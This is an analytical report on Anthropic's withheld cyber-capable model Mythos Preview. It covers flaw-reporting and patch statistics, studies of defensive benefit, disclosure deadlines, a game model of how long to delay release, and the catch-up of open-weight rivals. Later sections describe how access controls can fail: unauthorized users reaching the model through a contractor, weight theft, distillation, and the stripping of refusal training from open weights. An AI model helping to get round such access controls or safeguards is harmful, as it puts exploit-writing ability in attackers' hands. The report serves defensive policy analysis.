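Figures for all levels of severity allow a comparison with November. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, carried Anthropic's May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated its public dashboard:

| Flaws of all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
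| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws as in May, but the number of open reports had almost tripled.

The age of the reports no longer explains the shortfall. The flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May were all at least 164 days old by 2 November. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 967 would have remained. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn reports in September, and even if all of them were among the 1,596, more than 700 flaws would still have been open. Silent fixes would reduce that number further, but they would have to be very common to account for most of the rest.

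The rate of repair improved. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira, which calculated that in the spring Anthropic was reporting about 25 verified flaws a day, while maintainers visibly fixed about one and a half. Tuskira counted all 1,596 reports as verified, although nobody outside Anthropic had checked 1,129 of them. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed just over three. In Tuskira's data, maintainers typically acknowledged a report within about five hours, so they were not ignoring the reports.

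Garrity's September count of 26,153 suspected flaws, most of them unchecked, looks much worse. Only about a tenth had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed 0.8 per cent as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a suspected flaw as any distinct crash or hypothesis that the model produced, so the share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed is a better measure of repair. Anthropic's records were also inconsistent, with 421 patches on the dashboard at the time and 202 in the ledger. Garrity suspects that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and reviewed it too little.

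Garrity's severity figures are more damaging. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic's contractors had agreed with Claude much more often than the maintainers did. If nearly every flaw is marked high or critical, the ratings do little to help maintainers decide what to fix first.

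Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that more than 91 per cent of the checked flaws were real, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate reports than fixes. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it, though such reports still take up the maintainer's time.

By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of these had been reported to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so were duplicates, and Anthropic attributes the delay in reporting the rest to limited capacity. Confirming a flaw doesn't help defenders until it is reported, and a large collection of unreported flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

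Anthropic has tried to shorten the queue by letting maintainers choose to receive reports that the model writes and nobody checks. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for free if they qualify and ask to take part. Anthropic argues that its models' reports, mostly poor at the start of the year, have become good enough for this. The outside firms did confirm 94 per cent of the findings they had reviewed by November. Opting in lets maintainers with spare time get reports sooner without burdening the rest, but it doesn't give anyone more time to write patches.

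In August, Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. The fund pays in Claude credits, which help if the model can draft patches that maintainers trust, but maintainers can't use them to hire another reviewer.

### Mozilla and companies that fix their own code

In Firefox 150, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview and rated 180 of them highly severe. It fixed 423 flaws from all sources in April. By late May, the maintainers of 281 open-source projects had fixed a total of 97 flaws that Anthropic reported to them.

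Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code, decide what to fix first and control when a new version comes out. They connected the model to their existing systems for testing code automatically, removing duplicate reports, tracking bugs and checking patches. Eclypsium, a security company, notes that human engineers wrote and reviewed all 271 patches. The model made the search much faster, and Mozilla had enough people to deal with what it found.

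Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than the withheld one. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and private reports from outsiders. The number of repairs seems to depend more on who owns the code and how many people they employ than on which model found the flaws.

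Mozilla's figure of 271 includes only repaired flaws, however, so it can't show how many others remained unrepaired. Other Glasswing partners mostly published the number of flaws they had found. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic's update does not give the number Cloudflare had fixed.

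### Mosk's comparison of firms with and without the model

The best evidence on the large firms is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), by an economist at Queen Mary University of London. It uses 177,104 publicly disclosed flaws to compare firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that didn't. The 13 firms with access were the twelve launch partners (counting Anthropic itself) and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic's terms barred them from its models throughout the period. A second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms served as a check, but only until the end of May, since some of them may have joined Project Glasswing in June.

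Mosk measured how much each group's disclosures changed after the launch, and treated the difference between the two changes as the effect of access. This works if the two groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without access. Their trends did not clearly differ before the launch partners began using the model in March, and Mosk found no effect when repeating the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

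The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, each publishing about 36 extra flaws a month over an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their previous level. Disclosures also rose for flaws that automated tools can't confirm, such as missing permission checks. The number of disclosed flaws credited to the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32.

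The estimated rise depends heavily on the comparison group. Against the large non-Chinese firms, it was about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical evidence and only two months of data after the launch. But those firms could also use public American models, while Anthropic's terms denied Chinese firms even Claude Opus 4.6. When Mosk separated the period after Opus 4.6's February release from the period of access to Mythos Preview, the estimated effect of Mythos fell from about 120 per cent to about 60. Some of the doubling therefore probably came from other models or from firms searching harder.

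Repair did not slow down among the flaws Mosk could observe. Mosk measured this using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when it does so. Glasswing firms fixed these flaws about as quickly as before, or faster, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, the organisations that package Linux for users, still typically shipped fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws within a day of publication.

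This finding and Anthropic's account of overloaded maintainers can both be true, because they cover different work. Mosk's measures include only flaws that someone had fixed and disclosed, mostly at companies with large security teams. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies around 470 extra disclosures a month. Unless the rest were duplicates or harmless, thousands of flaws at those companies had yet to be fixed and disclosed, and Mosk accepts that repair may be the limit there.

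The programme also changed where outside researchers looked for flaws. Many earn bounties for reporting them, and they were now competing with the firms' own AI-assisted searches. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Researchers did not leave the field. If the pattern is real, firms without the model gained some of the benefit, which partly answers the complaint that Project Glasswing helped only its members.

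The effect is small in absolute terms, though. For researchers who had mostly studied Glasswing firms' code, it comes to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Some of the decline may also have started before the launch. Newcomers more than offset the decline, since outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall.

### Fewer exploited flaws, or more harmless ones

Mosk's most encouraging result concerns attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to the Chinese firms, that share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. The result depends somewhat on the comparison group and the period:

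| Change in the share of flaws exploited | Against Chinese firms | Against large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | −0.9 points, from 1.4% | −0.6 points, from 1.6% (not significant) |
| Within three months | −0.8 points, from 1.7% (not significant) | −1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Already exploited when published | −0.8 points, from 1.2% | −0.9 points, from 1.4% |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because firms disclose more flaws, so a lower share doesn't prove that the firms repaired flaws before attackers could use them. Suppose firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent. The firms then use a new model to find and disclose 1,200 more flaws that no attacker knew about. Attackers still exploit 14, so the share drops to about 0.6 per cent, although nobody has prevented an attack. That fall of almost 0.8 percentage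 points is nearly as large as the 0.9-point fall that Mosk found.

Mosk attributes the lower share to dilution, which is consistent with the number of exploited flaws. That number did not change significantly relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Because there are so few cases, the estimate's margin of error runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40 per cent, which is too wide to establish whether the programme prevented any attacks.

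The way people discover flaws also lowers the share. Companies often learn of a zero-day by catching someone using it, so it enters the record as an exploited flaw. When a model finds a flaw by reading code, no attack is needed to put it on the record. Adding many flaws found this way lowers the share even if attackers can still use every flaw they had.

Prevention should eventually reduce the number of zero-days that attackers use against Glasswing firms' products. The drop may take a while to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of their April to September exploits before the launch. If RAND's average exploit life of almost seven years is any guide, some of the exploits they hold could keep working for years unless defenders happen to find the same flaws. Attackers use only about four zero-days a month against these firms' products, so six months of data would be too little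 to detect even a large drop reliably.

Mosk's figures are evidence against Rescorla's fear that publishing more flaws would bring more attacks. A standard prediction system rated the additional flaws as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, yet attacks did not visibly increase. Attackers may have had more published flaws than they could use. That could change if they get a model that builds exploits as cheaply as Mythos Preview does.

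Anthropic could test more directly whether Project Glasswing prevents attacks. Its ledger records a hash and a date for each finding, including some it has yet to report. Whenever investigators catch attackers using a previously unknown flaw (a zero-day), Anthropic could check whether the flaw was already in the ledger. If 30 of the next 100 zero-days were, attackers and the model would clearly be finding some of the same flaws, and the ledger's dates would show how long defenders had to repair each one. If none were, much of the project's work would have gone into flaws that attackers hadn't been using, at least so far.

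### Whether 90 days is still the right period

Capable models affect the two periods of coordinated disclosure differently. The maintainer first has 90 days to produce a patch. After the patch is released, the finder waits about 45 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to update.

The argument for shortening the first period is that if someone else is likely to find the same flaw within weeks, 90 days of secrecy leaves users exposed for longer than it used to. Garrity expects more flaws to be found independently by several people the longer they go unreported. *Mythos exposed cybersecurity flaws. Here's how to respond* (2026), a commentary by the consultancy Cognizant, describes the 90-day window as designed for a slower era.

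But many software makers couldn't meet even the existing deadline. In Mosk's data, before Glasswing firms had the model, they fixed only 28 per cent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days, and other firms fixed about 35 per cent. Arora, Telang and Xu argue that a deadline works because a company that could patch sooner otherwise has too little reason to. A deadline can't do much for a volunteer with forty open reports. Publishing those flaws on day 91 would expose all forty to attackers while they were still unpatched, without giving the volunteer any more time to fix them.

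Chinese law avoids that outcome by forbidding researchers to publish details before a fix is available, but a company can then leave its customers exposed indefinitely without their knowledge. Limiting open reports per project seems better. A finder could send the most dangerous flaws first, keep the 90-day deadline for those, and send more as the maintainer closes them. Anthropic would hold more unreported flaws for longer, so this makes sense only for maintainers who have no spare capacity. Companies with their own security teams could work to a shorter deadline. Among Glasswing firms, the median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22 after they got the model, although a firm might not reserve the identifier until its fix is ready.

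The second period is based on the assumption that attackers need the technical details. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on published patches, Mythos Preview worked out some exploits from the patch within hours, which undermines that assumption. Withholding the details for 45 days still slows attackers who don't have such a model, but it does less to slow those who do. It also makes it harder for defenders to judge which patch to install first.

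Meanwhile, users have not become nearly as fast. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reported in October that many companies can still take weeks or months to install a patch. Tuskira estimates that a large company has a working fix in place three to five months after a flaw is privately reported. Part of that time is spent on testing, because a security fix can break something else. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages. A flaw in a shared component also requires many separate updates. Tuskira's example is ImageMagick, an image-processing program, where one flaw can affect 18 or more other packages.

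*Anthropic Mythos Found A Bug in Rejetto HFS* (Paganini, 2026) describes a critical flaw that Mythos helped uncover in a file-sharing program. The flaw let outsiders get past the login and run their own programs on the server, and attackers were already exploiting it by early October. A single case can't show whether they would have found it without the disclosure, but people running the old version needed to update quickly either way.

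No waiting period can solve this, because a patch has to be public before most people can install it. Maintainers can shorten the exposure by releasing the new version as soon as the repaired code becomes visible, and by announcing that it fixes a security flaw. A silent fix is worst for users, because an attacker who monitors the code can see the change, while many companies begin serious work on a patch only after a public advisory. Combining fixes also helps. Everyone who installed Firefox 150 closed all 271 flaws with one update, while an attacker would have had to work out an exploit for each flaw separately.

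## How long the delay should last and how long it can

Withholding a model delays attackers from using it to search for every flaw it can find, whereas a disclosure deadline controls when they learn about a single flaw. The delay should last long enough for defenders to repair the most dangerous flaws, but each extra week costs the developer sales and leaves defenders outside the programme without the model. The delay stops protecting anyone once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere.

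### A race in weekly rounds

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first by committing to a period in which only the defender has its new model, and the other two respond (a Stackelberg game).

The defender and the attacker then race over the same flaw, each taking one action per week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then use the exploit every week. Once the patch is out, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can work it out from the patch.

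Each action has a success rate, written κ (kappa), which is the probability that it succeeds in a given week. After a failure, the player tries again the next week with the same chance. A step with rate κ therefore takes 1/κ weeks on average, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. The expected time for a series of steps is the sum of the waits:

expected weeks = 1/κ₁ + 1/κ₂ + 1/κ₃ + …

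Landolt and colleagues assume that shipping a tested patch always succeeds and takes one week, and that a working exploit does one unit of damage a week until then. Once the patch ships, another 11 per cent of machines install it each week, so the damage stops about nine weeks later. They based this pace on the software industry's average of 63 days to deal with a flaw.

The lab can choose between three policies:

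- Public release: the defender and the attacker get the new model at the same time.
- Early access: the defender gets it at once, and the attacker gets it after a set number of weeks.
- Embargo: neither gets it during the game, which lasts 48 weeks.

The best policy maximizes the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay. Project Glasswing is a form of early access. Under an embargo, Mozilla would not have had the model either, so it helps to specify which of the two "withholding" means.

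### Who finishes first

Landolt and colleagues estimated these rates for Mythos Preview and for Claude Opus 4.6, the model attackers could already buy:

| Chance of success in one week | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work back from a patch to an exploit | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test a patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

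The chance of writing an exploit almost doubled, while the chances of writing and testing a patch rose by less than a third.

The following example is not from the paper, but it applies the paper's rates to a single flaw. It assumes that both sides start looking for the flaw in the same week and that the lab's policy doesn't change during the race.

If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to have a working exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1, or about 10.2 weeks, to ship a patch, so the exploit is ready about three weeks before the patch.

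If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, an exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 11.7 weeks. The defender still needs 10.2 weeks, so the patch now comes out first. Under an embargo, the defender also has to use Opus 4.6 and takes about 13.2 weeks, so the exploit comes first again.

| Policy | Exploit ready (average) | Patch shipped (average) | Chance that the exploit is ready in an earlier week |
|---|---|---|---|
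| Public release | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 69% |
| Embargo | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | 58% |
| Early access | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | 45% |

Chance decides many of these races, and the attacker would have an exploit before the patch almost half the time even if the defender had early access. Once the patch ships, machines take another nine weeks to install it, so the defender needs a little over 19 weeks from the start of the search to the last installation. If the attacker gets Mythos Preview before then, some machines will still be vulnerable.

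### The case for 24 weeks

Landolt and colleagues find that when an attacker and a defender race over two flaws, the lab should give defenders the model 24 weeks early. This lowers the attack frequency by about a fifth compared with a public release, from 0.34 to 0.27. Permanently holding the attacker at the level of Opus 4.6 would lower it only slightly further, to 0.26.

The researchers also calculated what happens if the lab always gives both sides its newest model. When both move from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender ends up hardly better off. Both sides work faster, but the attacker has fewer steps to complete, and people install patches no faster than before. In this game, the defender benefits mainly from having a better model than the attacker.

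The support for early access is much firmer than the support for making it last 24 weeks. The researchers repeated the calculation 150 times for a single flaw, drawing slightly different success rates each time. Early access was the best policy for Mythos Preview in 95 per cent of the runs. The best length was typically 12 weeks, compared with 24 for two flaws, and was between 9 and 15 weeks in most runs.

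The best length also depends on how much the lab loses for each week it waits. The researchers set this loss at 0.05, where 1 is the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has the patch. At that rate, a 24-week delay loses the lab 1.2 units and improves the defender's result by 3.48. No public data supports the 0.05, and the researchers present their results for a range of values. As the weekly loss rises, the best delay becomes shorter, and if the loss is high enough, the lab should release the model immediately.

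That cost is also the lab's own. If a lab loses more from waiting than society does, it will choose a shorter delay than would be best for everyone. The game leaves out what the public loses while it cannot use the model, and including that loss could make the best delay shorter.

### What the calculation leaves out

The success rates are estimates that the language model GPT-5.1 made from benchmark results, not measurements. It played a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The estimates fit Anthropic's tests poorly. The game gives Mythos Preview the same chance with every flaw in every week, but in the tests it turned some patches into exploits within hours and failed on more than half of the patches. For the flaws that the model can exploit, real attackers would be ready in much less than seven weeks.

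The game also allows too little time for patching. It has every machine patched within nine weeks, which is the industry's average repair time. If machines install a patch at a steady pace and the average machine takes nine weeks, the last one takes about eighteen.

The researchers allowed at most three flaws to keep the calculation manageable, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in about a month. The best delay doubled when the number of flaws went from one to two, but it might not keep growing at this rate. The defender in the game can take only one action a week, which is closer to what an overloaded volunteer can do than to what Mozilla's engineers can.

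The game also has only one defender, who always has the model, whereas most of the world's defenders did not have it in April. Landolt and colleagues leave differences between defenders to future work, along with safeguards and competition between labs. Other simplifications exaggerate the harm, since the attacker in the game cares only about doing damage, not about the cost of an attack.

The assumption that matters most for the length is that attackers get nothing better until the lab decides to release the model. Nobody steals it, and no rival builds one like it. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each week there is a probability r that attackers get an equivalent model from someone else. A planned delay of W weeks then gives defenders, on average, this many weeks of advantage:

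weeks of advantage = (1 − (1 − r)^W) ÷ r

If r is 5 per cent, a planned delay of 12 weeks gives about 9 weeks of advantage, and a planned delay of 24 weeks gives about 14. Doubling the delay adds only about five weeks because attackers may well have an alternative by then. This weakens the case for committing to a long delay in advance, but it doesn't justify releasing the model on the first day, because the early weeks are the most likely to be useful. Unlike the lab in the game, which has to fix the date at the start, a lab can also plan to wait only until an equivalent model appears and so avoid the remaining weeks of delay.

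### The 63 days that Anthropic waited

The 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5 equal nine weekly rounds of the game. That is well short of 24 weeks and at the bottom of the range for a single flaw. In the worked example, the average defender would not yet have shipped a patch by then, although some Glasswing partners had started weeks before the announcement.

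But Fable 5 has classifiers, so it did not give attackers what a public release gives them in the game, which has no option to release a model with safeguards. If the safeguards held, attackers still lacked access to Mythos after 9 June. The model without those safeguards remains restricted in December, almost 35 weeks after the announcement, so by that measure Anthropic has waited longer than the game's recommended 24 weeks.

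### OpenAI caught up within weeks

Anthropic did not expect to keep its lead for long. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that Mythos-level models would spread in six to twelve months, which would be between late November 2026 and late May 2027. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that such models were only months away.

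OpenAI needed much less time than that. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, among the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute has seen. By 14 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios had reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.5 has weaker benchmark results, especially against browser defences, but Anthropic led its closest competitor by only weeks on some kinds of target.

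Attackers did not gain the same ability on the same day. OpenAI put filters on the version for ordinary customers and continued to restrict its strongest cyber models. In November, it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of its Daybreak programme. Defenders can therefore keep their lead over attackers even after a competitor catches up with the developer, as long as the competitor also controls who uses its model.

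### Models that anyone can download

That protection disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that anyone with the weights can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI describes the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones as preparation time for defenders.

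The preparation time has been shrinking. For most of 2025, open-weight models performed like closed models released 6 to 10 months earlier. By the summer of 2026, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months. The best open-weight model it had tested by then was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in mid-June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated networks, where the model has to keep a long attack going, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

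Even so, Sivesind (2026) said in *Alert* on 1 July that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding flaws, citing tests by the security company Semgrep. Both judgements can be right, because Opus 4.6 was much closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the next to narrow the gap. In a joint test published on 23 July, it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the browser-engine benchmark, compared with 24 for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian news report, reports that in CAISI's runs of the same benchmark Mythos Preview scored 57.2, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Opus 4.8 38.1.

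Kimi K3's score of 32 per cent is more than half of Mythos Preview's, but this overstates its relative ability because the score gives credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models managed it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 came closer in the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to take over. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. According to UK AISI / CAISI, four closed models on general release had also taken over the network by then, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. Anyone with enough computing power could then run a model that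 can occasionally take over a small, undefended network without help.

### Whether GLM-5.3 ended the head start

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The weights came out in August, about 20 weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

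Anthropic concluded that the head start was over. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) stated at the end of September that malicious users now had access to models comparable to Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself and had no meaningful safeguards. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports one test that supports this. On a difficult set of exploit tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos 6 per cent, while Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. With success rates this low, though, a few lucky attempts can change the ranking.

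Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. In October, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but it trailed the leading closed ones. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the model 6 to 7 months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's combined index. Counted back from August, that would be the closed models' level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

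GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level in some exploit writing, but probably not in everything an intrusion requires. That was still a large change for attackers, who from late August could download a model to do some of the exploit writing that had required a human expert in April. Ahmed notes the obstacle that GLM-5.3 needs a lot of computing power to run, but this is a much smaller obstacle for a state or a rich criminal group than for a hobbyist.

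If GLM-5.3 counts as Mythos-level, the date Anthropic forecast was about three months too late. A forecast based on trends would have been further off. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, so a typical leading closed model would have reached its level in November 2026. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so one would have reached that level between March and June 2027.

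The length of a lead also depends on the test. Cheng and colleagues had models steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75 per cent more than the next best model. But the amount that Anthropic's best model could steal had been doubling every 0.7 months, so a 75 per cent lead is about 17 days of progress at that rate. The test used twelve contracts, so one or two large thefts could determine the result. Still, with a lead of seven months on one measure and 17 days on another, a developer has little basis for announcing a fixed date.

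### Attackers' models and defenders' models in the autumn

By November, open-weight models were doing very well on easier targets. The evaluation company Vals had models break into two simulated companies, and Mediafax reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives, while OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 81 per cent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the model had to use one company's network to reach another's. DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of the 31 objectives there, and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

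Open-weight models did best in a test by the Israeli company A Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws that the company had planted in web applications, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. GLM-5.3 was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The company built the applications for the test, so no model could have memorised them. But it gave every model the same 100 leads to follow and did not test any Mythos model, so the result does not show that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

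The best closed models have meanwhile improved. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern protections and no deliberately planted attack route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. A typical run of the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Nobody was watching the network, the models ran without their safeguards, and a configuration mistake let them start from a better position than AISI had intended.

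Landolt and colleagues' reasoning implies that defenders with December's models are still ahead of attackers with August's. This helps defenders with new code and new flaws, since they can search with a better model before attackers do. It helps much less at a hospital that has not installed the patches from May, because an attacker there may need nothing stronger than GLM-5.3. The head start on a particular set of flaws ends when attackers can exploit them, however good the defenders' newest model is.

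### If rivals will release one anyway

The release of GLM-5.3 gives critics a strong argument. If a Chinese company was going to publish a comparable model by August whatever Anthropic did, Anthropic gave up revenue and kept a useful tool from many defenders for only a temporary advantage.

The argument would succeed if defenders could do nothing useful in 20 weeks. In the worked example, finding one flaw, patching it and getting the patch installed takes slightly less time than that. Mozilla finished Firefox 150 much faster, and anyone who had installed it by August was safe from attackers who used GLM-5.3 to rediscover the flaws it fixed. People whose software is maintained by overloaded volunteers gained much less. The delay would have been nearly useless if GLM-5.3 had come out in May.

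The claim that rivals will publish anyway is also only partly true. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot have reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, it warned organisations about flaws in their systems, as Anthropic had done on a larger scale in April. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks.

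Anthropic's example probably deserves little credit for the Chinese companies' decisions. They were responding at least partly to their own government, which has reasons to keep strong cyber tools out of foreign hands. But their decisions show that a rival's release is a choice that laws and other companies' behaviour can influence. If every lab hurries to publish because it assumes the others will, the assumption comes true even if each would have preferred to wait.

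Restraint by most companies is not enough, however, because even one company's release is permanent. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models are already on people's computers, and no export ban can recall them. Ding and Anderson add that hackers have used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

Once a comparable model is freely available, withholding the original matters less to both attackers and defenders. Attackers gain less from its release, and defenders without access lose less by waiting, because they can run the open-weight model themselves, as Hugging Face did in July. By September, keeping the April version of Mythos Preview from the public had little remaining benefit. Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos 5.2 in December has to be the capabilities that model has beyond those of GLM-5.3.

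A developer that finishes a similarly large advance now should probably plan for four to seven months before attackers can download something comparable, and prepare for less. It could schedule the flaws that attackers could exploit most widely for repair in the first few weeks. China's proposed ban could lengthen the period if it takes effect and companies obey it. The recent trend suggests a shorter one. Woodward and Rogoyski, who studied the same results for Kimi K3, call the remaining gap "real but narrowing".

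## Whether access to the model can be controlled

The estimates of a four- to seven-month lead assume that attackers have to wait for another company to build a comparable model. They would not have to wait if they could steal Anthropic's model, use a partner's access to it, or get past the safeguards on the public version. A withheld model can also do damage while its developer tests it, as happened several times in 2026.

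### Theft of the model's files

Anyone who copied the weights of Mythos 5.2 and had enough computing power could use the model as freely as an open-weight one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early April its security team concluded the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold the weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to copy very large files out. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and the product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

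Mythos Preview was already in training in February, so for some months Anthropic was protecting it with defences that the company was still trying to bring up to standard. Outsiders can't tell from a list of measures whether those defences would now stop a foreign intelligence service.

A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its files, by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Engineers call this distillation, and Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to distill Claude. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but its owner can publish it without safeguards. Withholding a model makes distillation harder because few people can query the model.

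### The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview

On the day of the April announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview. They were still using it regularly two weeks later, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). They reportedly guessed the model's location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems. The Next Web says that someone working for a contractor appears to have helped, and that Anthropic had no evidence the access went beyond the vendor.

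These people could use the model but not copy it, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out. They seem to have done no harm. But Mythos Preview can write some exploits within hours, and an attacker with the same two weeks of access could have written many.

An attacker who can recruit an insider may not need to be a good hacker. A few forum users apparently reached an unreleased Claude model on the first day with a contractor's help, while the Russian-speaking criminal group never reached one.

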